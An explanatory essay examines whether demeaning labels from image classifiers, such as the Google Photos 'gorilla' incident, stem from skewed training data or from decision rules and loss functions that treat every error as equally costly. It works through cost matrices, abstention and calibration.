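# Representational harms in classifiers: alignment failure or data failure?

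## What is a representational harm, and what could make a classifier produce one?

An image classifier is a program that assigns one or more labels from a list to a photo. Technology companies use classifiers to make photo libraries searchable, group pictures and describe images to blind people. Most classifier mistakes, such as labelling a husky as a malamute, matter little. But classifiers have also made serious mistakes, such as labelling Black people as gorillas, linking people's faces to crime and putting insulting categories on portraits. Researchers call the damage that such labels do to a group's standing *representational harm*. Some researchers blame the photos the system learned from, while others blame the goal its developers set for it.

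### How a photo gets its label

Before a phone can find a photo of a husky in the snow when its owner searches for "husky", a classifier has to label the photo. To build the classifier, developers draw up a *label set*, the list of labels it may use, and collect example photos that already carry those labels. Apple's description of the software behind search in its Photos app refers to a fixed taxonomy, a list settled in advance with synonyms pointing to its entries. Apple trained early versions on a few million images. The iOS 16 version is first trained on a few hundred million images with accompanying text, and a small component on top does the labelling.

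During training, the model gives every label a probability for each example photo, and a *loss function* measures how wrong those probabilities are. Training changes the model's internal numbers (Apple's has about 16 million) in small steps to reduce the average loss. The most common loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. "Correct" here means only that somebody attached that label to the photo. For a husky photo, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave "husky" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels, so it is the same whether the other 0.9 went to "malamute" or to "toaster".

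After training, the classifier gives a new photo a score for each label, such as 0.62 for "husky", 0.30 for "malamute", 0.05 for "wolf" and smaller scores for the rest. A decision rule then selects what to show the user, either the most probable label or, in systems that allow several labels per photo, every label whose score passes a threshold. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, treat this as a separate step, with a choice that remains open after training.

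Before release, developers test the classifier on photos they kept out of training. Apple also tests on collections that imitate a typical user's library, and checks specifically for bias. Where it finds a weakness, it gathers more pictures of the relevant kind (people of varied appearance, poor light, old camera sensors) and has annotators review them.

The photo libraries a classifier is used on may not resemble the photos it was trained on. This difference between the data in training and the data in use is called *distribution shift*. Training on ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, makes this shift likely because about 45 percent of its pictures come from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 experiment in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on some categories, including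 "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries such as Pakistan or India. Even without a shift, a group can be rare in the training data. If pregnant people make up 5 percent of patients both in training and in use, the model still has few examples of them to learn from.

### What makes a harm representational

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew the distinction the field still uses between *allocative harms*, which withhold a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job, and *representational harms*, which lie in how a system depicts or categorises a social group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to image tagging, the task of putting descriptive labels on pictures. Taggers are seldom used to decide who gets a loan, but people read their labels, unlike the output of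 a car's obstacle detector. The labels can therefore affect what readers believe about a group and how much they respect it. On this view, the harm is to the whole group, including members who never appear in the photo.

Allocative harms have had far more attention than representational harms. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) attribute this partly to measurement, since researchers can count loans and compare the totals between groups, but social standing is hard to measure this way. They also think the allocative frame suited most of the cases that worried people at the time.

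Katzman and colleagues sort the representational harms of image tagging into four types.

*Reifying* a social group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. A gender classifier with two labels does this whichever label it assigns to a photo, because it is built on the assumptions that gender is visible in a person's appearance and that there are only two genders.

*Stereotyping* spreads an over-general belief that keeps a group in a lower place. Some taggers systematically put "nurse" on pictures of female doctors.

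*Demeaning* labels cast a group as less worthy of respect. A racial slur does this on any photo, while an ordinary label like "gorilla" does it when applied to a Black person, because of the long history of that comparison. Google Photos applied that label to Black people in 2015.

*Erasing* happens when a system fails to recognise a group or the things tied to its identity. For example, a tagger may have labels for Christian objects but none for a menorah.

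Some papers list five types of representational harm. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) takes its list from a 2021 workshop version of the same taxonomy. The fifth type is denying people the opportunity to self-identify, as when a system assigns someone an identity category without consent. In the 2023 version, Katzman and colleagues class this as a harm to individuals, which can in turn produce any of the four harms to groups.

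### Five places where the harm can enter

The menorah label is missing because of a decision somebody made about the label list before the classifier processed any photos. Other harms arise at later stages, or earlier, in the world the photos came from. The things to check are the data, the label set, the training loss, the choice of label and the testing before release.

Suresh and Guttag distinguish several faults that are all called "biased data". The sample may contain too few people from some group. The labels may be poor stand-ins for what the developers wanted to know. Or the data may be accurate, and the problem may lie in the world it records. Annotators can also introduce insults themselves. Wang and colleagues studied a captioning system, which writes a sentence about a picture instead of picking labels, on images from the standard COCO collection. They searched for four known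 insults, including calling Black men "boys", calling Black people animals and calling women "girls", which was the most frequent of the four. They found 27 offending captions by the machine and 178 among the human-written reference captions. The raw gap overstates the difference because each image has five human captions and only one machine caption.

A label set can cause harm through the labels it includes as well as the ones it leaves out. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a classifier to detect "criminality" in ID photos of convicts and non-convicts. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, calls the work negligent because there was ample evidence that police and courts discriminate in whom they suspect, charge and convict. A "criminality" label applies those judgments to people's faces. But Katzman and colleagues point out that a developer who removes every label tied to a group, to avoid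 insulting it, may erase the group instead. They suggest that a social media company and the maker of a tool for blind users could reasonably make different choices about which labels to keep.

A classifier could produce representational harms because of the training loss its developers chose. Suresh and Guttag use the term "learning bias" for modelling choices that widen gaps in performance, and note that minimising cross-entropy can leave a classifier with more false positives than people would want. Shrinking a model can widen these gaps too, because its limited capacity goes to the most frequent features and performance on rare ones suffers most. This problem is hard to attribute to the data or the objective alone, since more even data could reduce it.

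The choice of label gets less attention than it deserves. Suresh and Guttag describe the threshold step but don't give it a separate category among their seven sources of harm. A developer can change this step without collecting more photos or retraining the model. For example, Wang and colleagues mention requiring a higher score for an animal label when the picture also contains people.

Testing affects whether anyone notices a bad label in time, though it does not create the label. Dark-skinned women make up 7.4 percent of Adience and 4.4 percent of IJB-A, two common collections of face photos. If a classifier failed on half of a group with a 4.4 percent share and got everyone else right, its overall accuracy would still be 97.8 percent. A test collection with no pictures of some situation gives no information about that situation, a limit that Wang and colleagues acknowledge for their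 own measurements.

### Two accounts of the same mistake

According to the data account, a classifier produces demeaning labels because its training photos lacked some kinds of people or misrepresented them, so it predicts poorly for those people. On this account, the mistake is a *data failure* that better data would remove. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, stated the general view in a 2020 comment quoted by Stinson: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He was writing about a tool for sharpening blurry faces, not a classifier, that had turned Barack Obama into a white man. LeCun added that if the same system were trained on photos from Senegal, everyone would look African.

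According to the objective account, any classifier will make some mistakes, and the fault lies in building this one as if calling a person a gorilla were no worse than confusing two breeds of dog. A system that treated the first mistake as worse would withhold the label "gorilla" unless the evidence for it was very strong. On this account, the mistake is an *alignment failure*, a mismatch between what a system is built or trained to pursue and what the people responsible for it want.

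*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) draws a similar distinction between data-driven and design-driven bias, and describes the two as reinforcing each other. Design here includes evaluation metrics as well as optimisation objectives. Evidence that the data don't fully explain a harm is therefore not yet evidence that the objective is at fault, because the problem could instead lie in the label set or the testing.

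Suresh and Guttag use two invented cases to show why the choice between the accounts matters in practice. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, adds records of more women, and the model improves. A colleague finds that his hiring model underrates women and adds data on more women, but nothing changes. His training labels were ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings came from the same source and reflected the same prejudice. Both cases are data failures in a broad sense, but collecting more data could repair only the first.

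If the data caused the gorilla label, the people who gather and annotate photos must act, and a repair means a model that makes fewer mistakes about the people it used to get wrong. Hiding the label would only conceal the problem. If the objective caused it, responsibility lies with the people who set the loss and the thresholds, and ultimately with those who decide how bad each mistake is. A repair could then succeed without improving overall accuracy, or even while lowering it, and hiding the label might count as a crude repair.

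Stinson separates the question of where in a system the bias sits from the question of who is morally responsible for it. People who gathered a skewed dataset may not have acted irresponsibly, and a model built with good intentions may still be biased. Stinson's favourite counterexample to the view that bias comes only from data involves no machine learning. School boards in the Toronto area filled online classes in alphabetical order by surname, so the only data to fix were the children's names. When the boards ran short of teachers, children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons.

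Each kind of repair also requires developers to anticipate the harm. According to the researcher Hooker, cited in *Bias in the Machine*, developers can fix the data only if they know beforehand which sensitive attributes lie behind the harm and have complete, reliable labels for those attributes. They can rarely meet both conditions. Developers who want to penalize certain mistakes more heavily than others must also think of those mistakes first, and Katzman and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every harmful pairing of label and image in advance.

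## What happened at Google Photos, and how did Google explain it?

The best-known case of a demeaning label comes from Google Photos, released as a stand-alone app in May 2015. The app sorted a user's pictures into folders by what they showed, such as "dogs" or "birthday party". In June it filed photos of two Black people under "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label, but it never published a technical account of the mistake. The evidence about the cause consists of short remarks by current and former Google staff and what journalists found when they searched the app.

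### Eighty photos from one concert

Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software developer in Brooklyn, found the folder on Sunday 28 June. In WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), he recalled that the app had correctly recognised his brother's graduation but labelled a series of photos of him and a friend at a concert "gorilla". "Of all derogatory terms to use, that one came up," he said, and he traced the comparison to the days of slavery.

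*Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (Metz, 2021) reports that the folder held more than 80 photos, which Alciné had taken nearly a year earlier in Prospect Park. Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter and asked Google what kind of sample images it had used. *Google Apologizes For Tagging Photos Of Black People As ‘Gorillas’* (The Huffington Post, 2015) reproduces another post, in which he wrote that the app did this only with photos he had with that friend.

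The app mislabeled 80 photos, so this was more than a single stray error. But the photos came from the same event and probably share the same light, clothing and camera, so a feature that caused one wrong label would cause many more. The folder therefore doesn't show how often the app made this mistake with Black people in general.

### From repair to removal

Yonatan Zunger, then Google's chief architect of social products, replied to Alciné on Twitter. The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quotes him calling the mistake "100% not OK" and placing it high on his list of bugs "you 'never' want to see happen". Google first tried to repair the system. When that didn't fully work, it removed the "gorilla" label from the app. WNYC reports that the problem was resolved 14 hours after Alciné's tweet, and The Huffington Post reports that Google removed the label the next day.

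Zunger also said that Google was working on longer-term fixes involving both language ("words to be careful about in photos of people") and recognition, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

Google's first public response contained a version of both the alignment account and the data account. It included caution about certain words, which is a rule for choosing labels, like the stricter threshold for animal labels that Wang and colleagues later suggested. Such a rule requires someone to decide first which words are insulting. The response also included better recognition of dark-skinned faces, which is the fix that follows from the data account. Removing the "gorilla" label was cruder than either fix, because pictures of gorillas lost the label too.

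Zunger added that Google had earlier tagged people "of all races" as dogs, and that its face recognition had struggled with skin tones and lighting. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) adds low picture resolution to the difficulties he named. The app often confused other species too, and the BBC mentions a May 2015 report that it was tagging dogs as horses.

### Journalists search for apes

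In 2018, WIRED tested Google Photos with a collection of 40,000 images. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. Google acknowledged that it had blocked these terms and, according to Techdirt, said it would keep them blocked until it had solved the problem. This is *label blocking*, which means preventing a system from ever showing a given label.

WIRED found that the "gorilla" label was still available in Cloud Vision, Google's image-recognition service for outside developers. But this doesn't show how often Cloud Vision would apply the label to a person, the mistake Google Photos had made.

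The New York Times article *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) describes a smaller test of more products. Reporters chose 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects and searched for them in four companies' photo services. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) and prog.world's *Why Google and Apple Photo Search Can’t Find Monkeys* relay the results.

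| Service | Searches for other animals | Searches for apes and monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Found them, including cats and kangaroos | Found none |
| Apple Photos | Found them | Missed most primates; "gorilla" returned only pictures with that word in them, such as one of Gorilla Tape |
| Amazon Photos | Found them, along with animals that looked similar | Found them, but "gorilla" returned many other primates too |
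| Microsoft OneDrive | Found none | Found none |

Forty-four images are too few to measure an error rate, but they are enough to show a gap this consistent, because the same app found other animals, such as kangaroos, in the same collection. Microsoft's OneDrive also missed the gorillas, but it missed every other animal too, so its result is not evidence of a block on apes.

The reporters also tried Google Lens, a tool that searches the web using a photo. Lens could give a dog's likely breed, but for a gorilla, chimpanzee, baboon or orangutan it gave no name and offered only "visual matches". For a gorilla, these were other photos of gorillas, so the software could evidently match gorillas to each other even though it didn't name them.

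In 2018 Google confirmed that it had blocked four terms. By 2023, searches for baboons and orangutans failed too, so the restriction covered more than those four. But both Google Photos and Apple Photos could find lemurs, which are also primates. Lemurs look less like people than apes do, and "lemur" is not a racial insult. Either or both of these facts could explain the exception.

Apple's gap was at least four years old by then. *Suggested searches in Apple Photos* (2019) reports that a search for "gorilla" on an iPhone returned no results, even though the collection included photos of gorillas. Apple declined to comment to the New York Times, so the idea that it blocked the labels to avoid insulting people is an inference. It is a reasonable one, since the same app recognized other animals, and AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*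 describes an iPhone that filed photos of Black people under "Animal". AI Incident Database's *Incident 587*, a catalogue entry on the 2023 test, says only that Google and Apple were "possibly" avoiding the risk of racial stereotypes.

These searches tested whether the apps could find apes, but they couldn't show whether Google's classifier still mistook Black people for gorillas, because Google Photos didn't display the gorilla label on any photo.

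### Does the gap remain in 2026?

Google has since rebuilt the search. Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini AI models, lets people ask for pictures in ordinary sentences. Google's help page *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* describes the feature as experimental and doesn't mention blocked terms. After users complained that simple searches should return more photos faster, Google brought parts of the older search into Ask Photos. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that Google then promised a simple switch back to the classic version. Someone who searches for "gorilla" today may therefore be using either system or a mixture of the two.

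No outlet appears to have repeated the ape test on either search in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is anecdotal and comes from *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026), which reports complaints that Ask Photos often struggles with simple tasks such as finding a monkey at the zoo. If the block is still in place, it would cause that failure, but so would a poor search engine, and the same article describes a user who could no longer find photos by the text in them.

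Google still blocks some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) found in August that both Ask Photos and classic search refused "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints", even in places where cannabis is legal. It is unknown whether the names of apes are still blocked. Repeating the 2023 test would settle this in an afternoon, provided the testers tried both kinds of search and included other animals for comparison.

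### Too few photos of Black people

Two former Google employees told the New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people. PetaPixel attributes this explanation to Google itself, which would make it an official admission, but the Times got it from the former employees.

Alciné suspected the training data from the start. He later told Metz that building an AI system is like making lasagna, because getting the ingredients wrong early on ruins the whole dish. As a programmer, he was making an informed guess, since he had seen the app's output but not its data.

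Zunger recalled events differently in an essay written two years after the incident, when he had left Google. He wrote that the training data had included a wide range of people of all races and colours, and that the system had also labelled white people as dogs and seals. He thought part of the problem was photography itself, because the usual standards for a good picture still favour white faces.

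Zunger had been the technical leader of the part of Google that included Photos, so he was well placed to know, but he also had a reason to defend the work. The two versions could both be true, because a collection can include people of every colour and still contain few Black people, or few photos of them at an evening concert. If poor exposure of dark skin was the main problem, more photos of the same quality might have helped only a little. Google has not published a count of the training photos by skin tone and lighting, though even a rough one would do much to settle the question.

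The simplest version of the data explanation doesn't easily account for the white people labelled as dogs and seals, since nobody suggests that Google had too few photos of white people. How much this matters depends on how often each mistake happened, which nobody outside Google knows. If the classifier called white people dogs about as often as it called Black people gorillas, uneven data explains little, and the difference in harm comes almost entirely from what the words mean. If the gorilla mistake was a hundred times as common, the former employees' explanation looks much stronger.

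Google continued to treat recognition of darker skin as a data problem in at least one other product. In 2019 it paid contractors to collect face scans from more dark-skinned people for a phone's face recognition.

### Benefit and risk

By 2023, Google was defending the block differently. Its spokesman told the New York Times that the company had stopped Photos from labelling anything as a monkey or an ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". This explanation is not about the training data, and it could apply even to a very accurate classifier.

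The size of Google Photos helps explain the block. According to Shah, the service has more than 1.5 billion monthly users and stores trillions of files. If one trillion of those files were photos of people, and a greatly improved classifier called a person a gorilla once in ten million photos, it would still make the mistake 100,000 times. The label's benefit is convenience for people who want to find their gorilla pictures, and most people have few or none. Blocking is the extreme case of a rule that weighs the harm of mistakes against the benefit of a label, in which no score is high enough to justify showing it.

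Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who built Google's Ethical AI team, defended the removal on the same grounds. Google fired her in 2021 in a dispute. She had no obvious reason to favour the company, so her agreement carries more weight than the spokesman's statement.

Even so, the reason for keeping the block is weak evidence about what caused the mistake. Hiding the label would have stopped the insult whether the cause was too little data or an objective that ignored how harmful different errors are. A company might also hide a label because collecting better data is slow and might not work.

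Zunger's remarks from 2015 are better evidence for the objective account. He described the mistake as one of those that engineers never want to see, and he knew that Google's software had tagged people as animals before. So people at Google considered some mistakes far worse than others and had some warning of this kind of mistake. Yet the app they released labeled dozens of photos of people "gorilla". If nothing in the system made it harder to label a person "gorilla" than to label a horse "dog", the system didn't reflect its own engineers' priorities. However, Zunger was speaking after the event, when it was easy to see that this mistake was among the worst.

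The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio doubted that engineers could teach a machine such priorities in general. He told WNYC that people would have to explain specific mistakes to the machine, and that it would need thousands or millions of examples to catch all the different types. His answer combines the two accounts, because the machine lacks judgment about mistakes and would need more data to learn it. Engineers wouldn't need millions of examples for a single notorious label, since they could write a rule by hand, as Zunger's list of words to be careful about would have done. The difficulty Bengio described applies to insults that nobody has thought to list.

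Bengio was asked whether companies should use the technology if it could offend people this badly. He said the choice was theirs and that they would have to deal with the mistakes.

### The testers

Alciné also told The Huffington Post that a diverse team of testers could have caught the mistake by trying the app on themselves. African Americans and Latinos together made up 5 percent of Google's workforce at the time. Techdirt raises the same possibility in its case study, and mentions that the photo site Flickr's tagger had also labelled Black people "ape" or "animal".

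Google later had a similar problem, which supports him. According to a New York Times report retold by prog.world, a Nest home-security camera that uses AI to tell familiar people from strangers mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. Google fixed the problem before customers could use the product.

The classifier made much the same kind of mistake as in 2015, but this time only the testers saw it. Better testing can keep a mistake from reaching users, whatever its cause. The episode also suggests that whatever Google had learned from Photos didn't prevent the problem from returning in a new product. Blocking would have been a poor remedy, because a security camera that can't report animals will raise a lot of false alarms. The account leaves out what the engineers changed, though a successful repair would be better evidence about the cause than a hidden label.

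### What Google has not disclosed

Google hasn't disclosed how it trained the 2015 classifier, what score a label needed before the app showed it, or whether the app applied any special rule to pictures of people. It also hasn't said what its engineers tried in the hours before they removed the label. If they raised the required score for "gorilla" and the wrong labels persisted, the classifier was confidently wrong, and a modest penalty for the mistake would not have prevented it. If they never tried this, it is still unknown whether such a penalty would have been enough.

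Outsiders can't tell how Google blocked the label. Google may have deleted "gorilla" from the label set and retrained the model without it. It may instead have kept the model and hidden the label from users, or blocked the word in search. A search for gorillas returns nothing in each case. But if the model still produces a score for "gorilla", Google can count how often photos of people score high, to find out whether recognition has improved since 2015. Outsiders can't do this in Google Photos, because the block hides both correct and incorrect "gorilla" labels.

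## What does it mean to treat every error as equally costly?

On the objective account, Google built Photos as if all mistakes were equally bad, whether or not any engineer believed they were. A developer makes this assumption simply by having a classifier show its most probable label, because that rule is sure to be the best one only if every mistake is equally bad.

### Choosing a label by its expected cost

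The simplest way to score a label is *0-1 loss*, which is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. If P(j|x) is the probability that j is the true label of photo x, then a classifier that shows label i has an expected 0-1 loss of 1 − P(i|x), the probability that i is wrong. Showing the most probable label minimizes this loss, so someone who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible should follow the equal-cost rule.

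Mistakes that differ in cost call for a *cost matrix*, a table whose entry C(i,j) is the cost of showing label i when the true label is j. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general rule, which is to show the label with the lowest expected cost. For label i, that cost is

Σⱼ P(j|x) C(i,j)

The expected cost of showing label i for an input x is the sum, over every label j that could be true, of j's probability times the cost of showing i when j is true. If right labels cost nothing and every wrong label costs the same amount c, this sum is c × (1 − P(i|x)), so the best label is the most probable one. If the costs differ, a less probable label may be better. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

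With two labels, 0 and 1, the rule becomes a threshold. Let p be the probability that the true label is 1. Showing label 1 is best when p is at least

p* = (C(1,0) − C(0,0)) / (C(1,0) − C(0,0) + C(0,1) − C(1,1))

If correct labels cost nothing, the probability threshold for showing label 1 is the cost of wrongly showing it divided by the sum of the costs of the two possible mistakes. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. If wrongly showing "gorilla" costs 1,000 and wrongly showing "person" costs 1, the threshold for "gorilla" is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

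For systems that show every label whose score passes a threshold, the formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from the threshold how much worse one kind of error is assumed to be than the other. A threshold of 0.8 is right only if showing a wrong label is four times as bad as leaving out a correct one. A developer who sets 0.8 for the whole label set has assumed that ratio for "gorilla" as well as for "kangaroo".

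For some labels the threshold should be low. *First connection with machine learning* (2024), a teaching text, describes a woman who wants to find every photo of her dead cat. Missing one would hurt her more than having to delete a few wrong ones by hand, and the values the text assigns to these preferences give a threshold of one third. In a simulation with 10,000 photos, the equal-cost rule was right 65 percent of the time and a rule based on her preferences 61 percent, but the second rule satisfied her preferences better, scoring 5,788 points against 4,426.

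The same text gives a starker example of a factory that tests electronic components. Accepting a good component earns 1, accepting a bad one loses 11, and discarding either earns nothing. Over 100,000 simulated components, the equal-cost rule was right 87 percent of the time but lost about 26,000, while the expected-cost rule was right 73 percent of the time and earned about 10,000. Most of the difference came from components with a 20 percent chance of failing. The equal-cost rule accepted them because they were probably good, at an average loss of 1.4 each. High test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a classifier's mistakes do little damage.

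### Giving no label

A photo app can leave a photo unlabelled instead of choosing between "person" and "gorilla". Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for abstaining, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives it in modern notation. If every mistake costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the classifier should abstain whenever its highest probability is at most 1 − c. With c at 0.1, it shows a label only when that probability is above 0.9.

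This version of the rule still treats all mistakes alike, so it would show a label with a probability of 0.95 whether that label was "malamute" or "gorilla". *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule for any set of costs. The classifier finds the label with the lowest expected cost, and abstains if that cost is higher than the cost of abstaining.

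Franc and colleagues also address the problem that the two costs may have no common unit. It is hard to say how many inconvenient searches equal one racial insult. A developer can avoid this comparison by limiting the average cost of the labels the system shows, then labelling as many photos as that limit allows. Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy is again to withhold a label when its expected cost passes some threshold. The developer still has to say how much worse one mistake is than another.

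### What training with cross-entropy assumes

All these rules start from probabilities, which the model learns in training. People often attribute the equal-cost assumption to that training. Cross-entropy loss contains no costs, and for any one photo it depends only on the probability that the model gave to the correct label. *Not all Mistakes are Equal* (Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues, 2020) concludes that developers who train with it ignore the risk of wrong decisions. But a model trained this way doesn't necessarily treat all mistakes as equal, because it only supplies probabilities, and somebody else decides what to do with them.

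Suppose a training collection contains many blurred photos that look alike, and 80 percent show gorillas and 20 percent show people. A model that gives "gorilla" a probability of 0.80 for these photos has an average cross-entropy of 0.50. If it gives 0.99, it does slightly better on the gorillas and much worse on the people, and the average rises to 0.93. If it gives 0.50, the average is 0.69. The average is lowest when the model gives the true share, 0.80. Statisticians call a loss with this property *strictly proper*.

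The same holds when there are many labels. Some dogs that look like huskies are malamutes, so a model that gave its leftover probability to "toaster" instead of "malamute" would have a very high loss on those dogs.

An ideal learner trained with cross-entropy would give the true probabilities, which the expected-cost rule can combine with any set of costs. The equal-cost assumption enters afterwards, when the developer has the system pick the most probable label. For the methods he studied, Elkan recommended training the model in the ordinary way and then choosing labels by expected cost. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) notes that this spares developers from retraining when the costs change.

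*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between learning how to classify and choosing a label, and points out that the loss function affects both. Because real learners are not ideal, experiments are needed to find out whether it helps to put the costs into training as well.

### The gorilla label, worked through

For one of the blurred photos, the model gives "gorilla" a probability of 0.80 and "person" 0.20. Using invented costs, calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000, calling a gorilla a person costs 1, and showing no label costs 0.1 for the small inconvenience of making the photo harder to find.

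| What the app shows | Cost if it is a person (probability 0.20) | Cost if it is a gorilla (probability 0.80) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gorilla" | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| "Person" | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| No label | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the app treats every error as equally bad, it picks "gorilla", which is by far the worst of the three options. If it had to choose a label, it should choose "person", although that is probably wrong. Since it can abstain, it should show no label.

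The app should choose "gorilla" only if that label's expected cost, 1,000 × P(person), is below 0.1, which requires the probability of a person to be below 0.0001, or one in 10,000. It should choose "person" when the probability of a gorilla is below 0.1, and give no label between these limits. If the app couldn't abstain, "gorilla" would be the better label once the probability of a person fell just below one in 1,000, so the option to abstain makes the requirement about ten times as strict.

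A real cost matrix would be harder to fill in than the table, which has a single column for people even though "gorilla" is a worse insult to a Black person than to a white one. Elkan allows costs to vary from case to case, as when a bank's loss from a fraudulent payment depends on the amount paid. But the bank knows that amount, while a photo app would have to infer people's race to set the cost, which would itself be a representational harm. It would be simpler to use the highest cost for everyone.

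### When the label disappears

If the penalty for calling a person a gorilla rises to 1 million, the app may show the label only when the probability of a person is below one in 10 million. The standard final step of a neural network never produces a probability of exactly zero, so for any collection of photos, a high enough penalty would prevent the label from ever appearing. Users would then see the same results as under label blocking.

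A label can also drop out of use because correct uses of it bring too little benefit. Elkan prefers to count benefits, measured from the situation before the decision, because it is easy to measure costs from inconsistent baselines. For example, the cost matrix for a well-known loan dataset assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would not, though the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. In the worked example, a correct "gorilla" label has a benefit of 0.1 compared with no label, and mislabelling one person cancels the benefit of nearly 10,000 correctly labelled gorillas.

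If a correct label has no benefit, no probability that it is correct is high enough to justify showing it. Elkan's test is that you never need to choose an option that costs at least as much as another whatever the truth is. A "gorilla" label that helps nobody when it is right and insults somebody when it is wrong fails this test, because showing no label is never worse.

Google's 2023 defence of its block fits this reasoning, but it doesn't show whether Google thought the harm was enormous, the benefit tiny or the classifier unreliable, since any of these could lead to the same decision. Unlike the expected-cost rule, a block withholds the label even when the chance of a mistake is negligible.

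### When the probabilities are wrong

Suppose the model gives a certain kind of photo a 0.00001 probability of showing a person, but one in 100 such photos does. Using the model's estimate, the expected cost of showing "gorilla" is 0.01, below the 0.1 for showing no label, so the rule allows it. The real expected cost is 10, a hundred times the cost of showing no label.

Raising the cost assigned to the insult doesn't help much. At 5,000 instead of 1,000, the app would still show the label, and the real expected cost would be 50. The rule would withhold the label only if the assigned cost were above 10,000. A developer could set it that high to make up for the model's mistake, but they would have to know about the mistake already, and the figure would no longer describe how bad the insult is.

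A loss that favours true probabilities can still leave an imperfect learner with one that is wrong by a factor of 1,000, because the pressure to correct an error depends on how much the loss would fall if the error went away. Correcting this one would lower the average cross-entropy on such photos by about 0.059. The gain is roughly the same from correcting a model that gives "husky" 0.67 when husky and malamute are equally likely. Training therefore puts about as much pressure on a slight overconfidence about dogs as on a mistake that would let an insult through. In this sense, assuming that all errors are equally bad affects real training, even though it would make no difference to an ideal learner.

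Researchers have known for decades that Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the exact probabilities cannot be known in practice.

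The usual repair is *calibration*, which means adjusting the model's probabilities until they match how often it is right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that, for two-way decisions, calibrating the probabilities and then applying the cost-based threshold is the best anyone can do with the model's scores alone. If the true rate never falls as the score rises, moving the threshold without calibrating works equally well. Either way, the developer needs to measure the true rates. To be 95 percent confident that people appear in fewer than one in 10,000 of the photos that the model is nearly certain show gorillas, a tester would have to check about 30,000 such photos and find no people.

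Even then, calibration only guarantees that the probabilities are right on average. Suppose the model gives each of 100,000 photos a 0.00005 probability of showing a person, and five of them do. The model is perfectly calibrated on these photos. But if all five are among 500 dim evening shots, the real rate in those shots is one in 100. Showing "gorilla" on all 100,000 photos would cost 5,000 and showing it on none would cost 10,000, so the rule shows it on all of them. Withholding it only from the evening shots would cost 50.

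No threshold can do that, because all 100,000 photos have the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variation among cases with the same score *grouping loss*, and found that it can add more cost than poor calibration does. To reduce it, developers have to improve the model itself or correct its probabilities separately for different kinds of photo. Both require collecting photos of the people the model misclassifies, which is the remedy in the data account.

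### Russell's argument

The best-known version of the objective account comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who distinguishes two jobs that a trained network can do in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a perceptual role, the network passes on probabilities, such as 70 percent for a Norfolk terrier and 30 percent for a Norwich terrier, and the rest of the system decides what to do. Russell sees no problem with this, and thinks even a safe superintelligent system would need perception that was as accurate and well calibrated as possible. The trouble starts when the network's output becomes a decision, such as posting a label. That action has consequences, so unless the labels are always right, somebody has to specify how bad each kind of mistake is.

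Russell applies this to Google Photos. He says it is unclear exactly how the error occurred, but "almost certain" that Google's learning algorithm minimised a fixed loss function that assigned every error the same loss. It would then have treated calling a person a gorilla as no worse than mixing up the two terriers, which was plainly not what Google or its users wanted. Russell's lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) briefly make the same point, describing the old approach as minimising loss with, "typically", a uniform loss matrix, then listing a human classified as a gorilla and millions spent on the public relations disaster.

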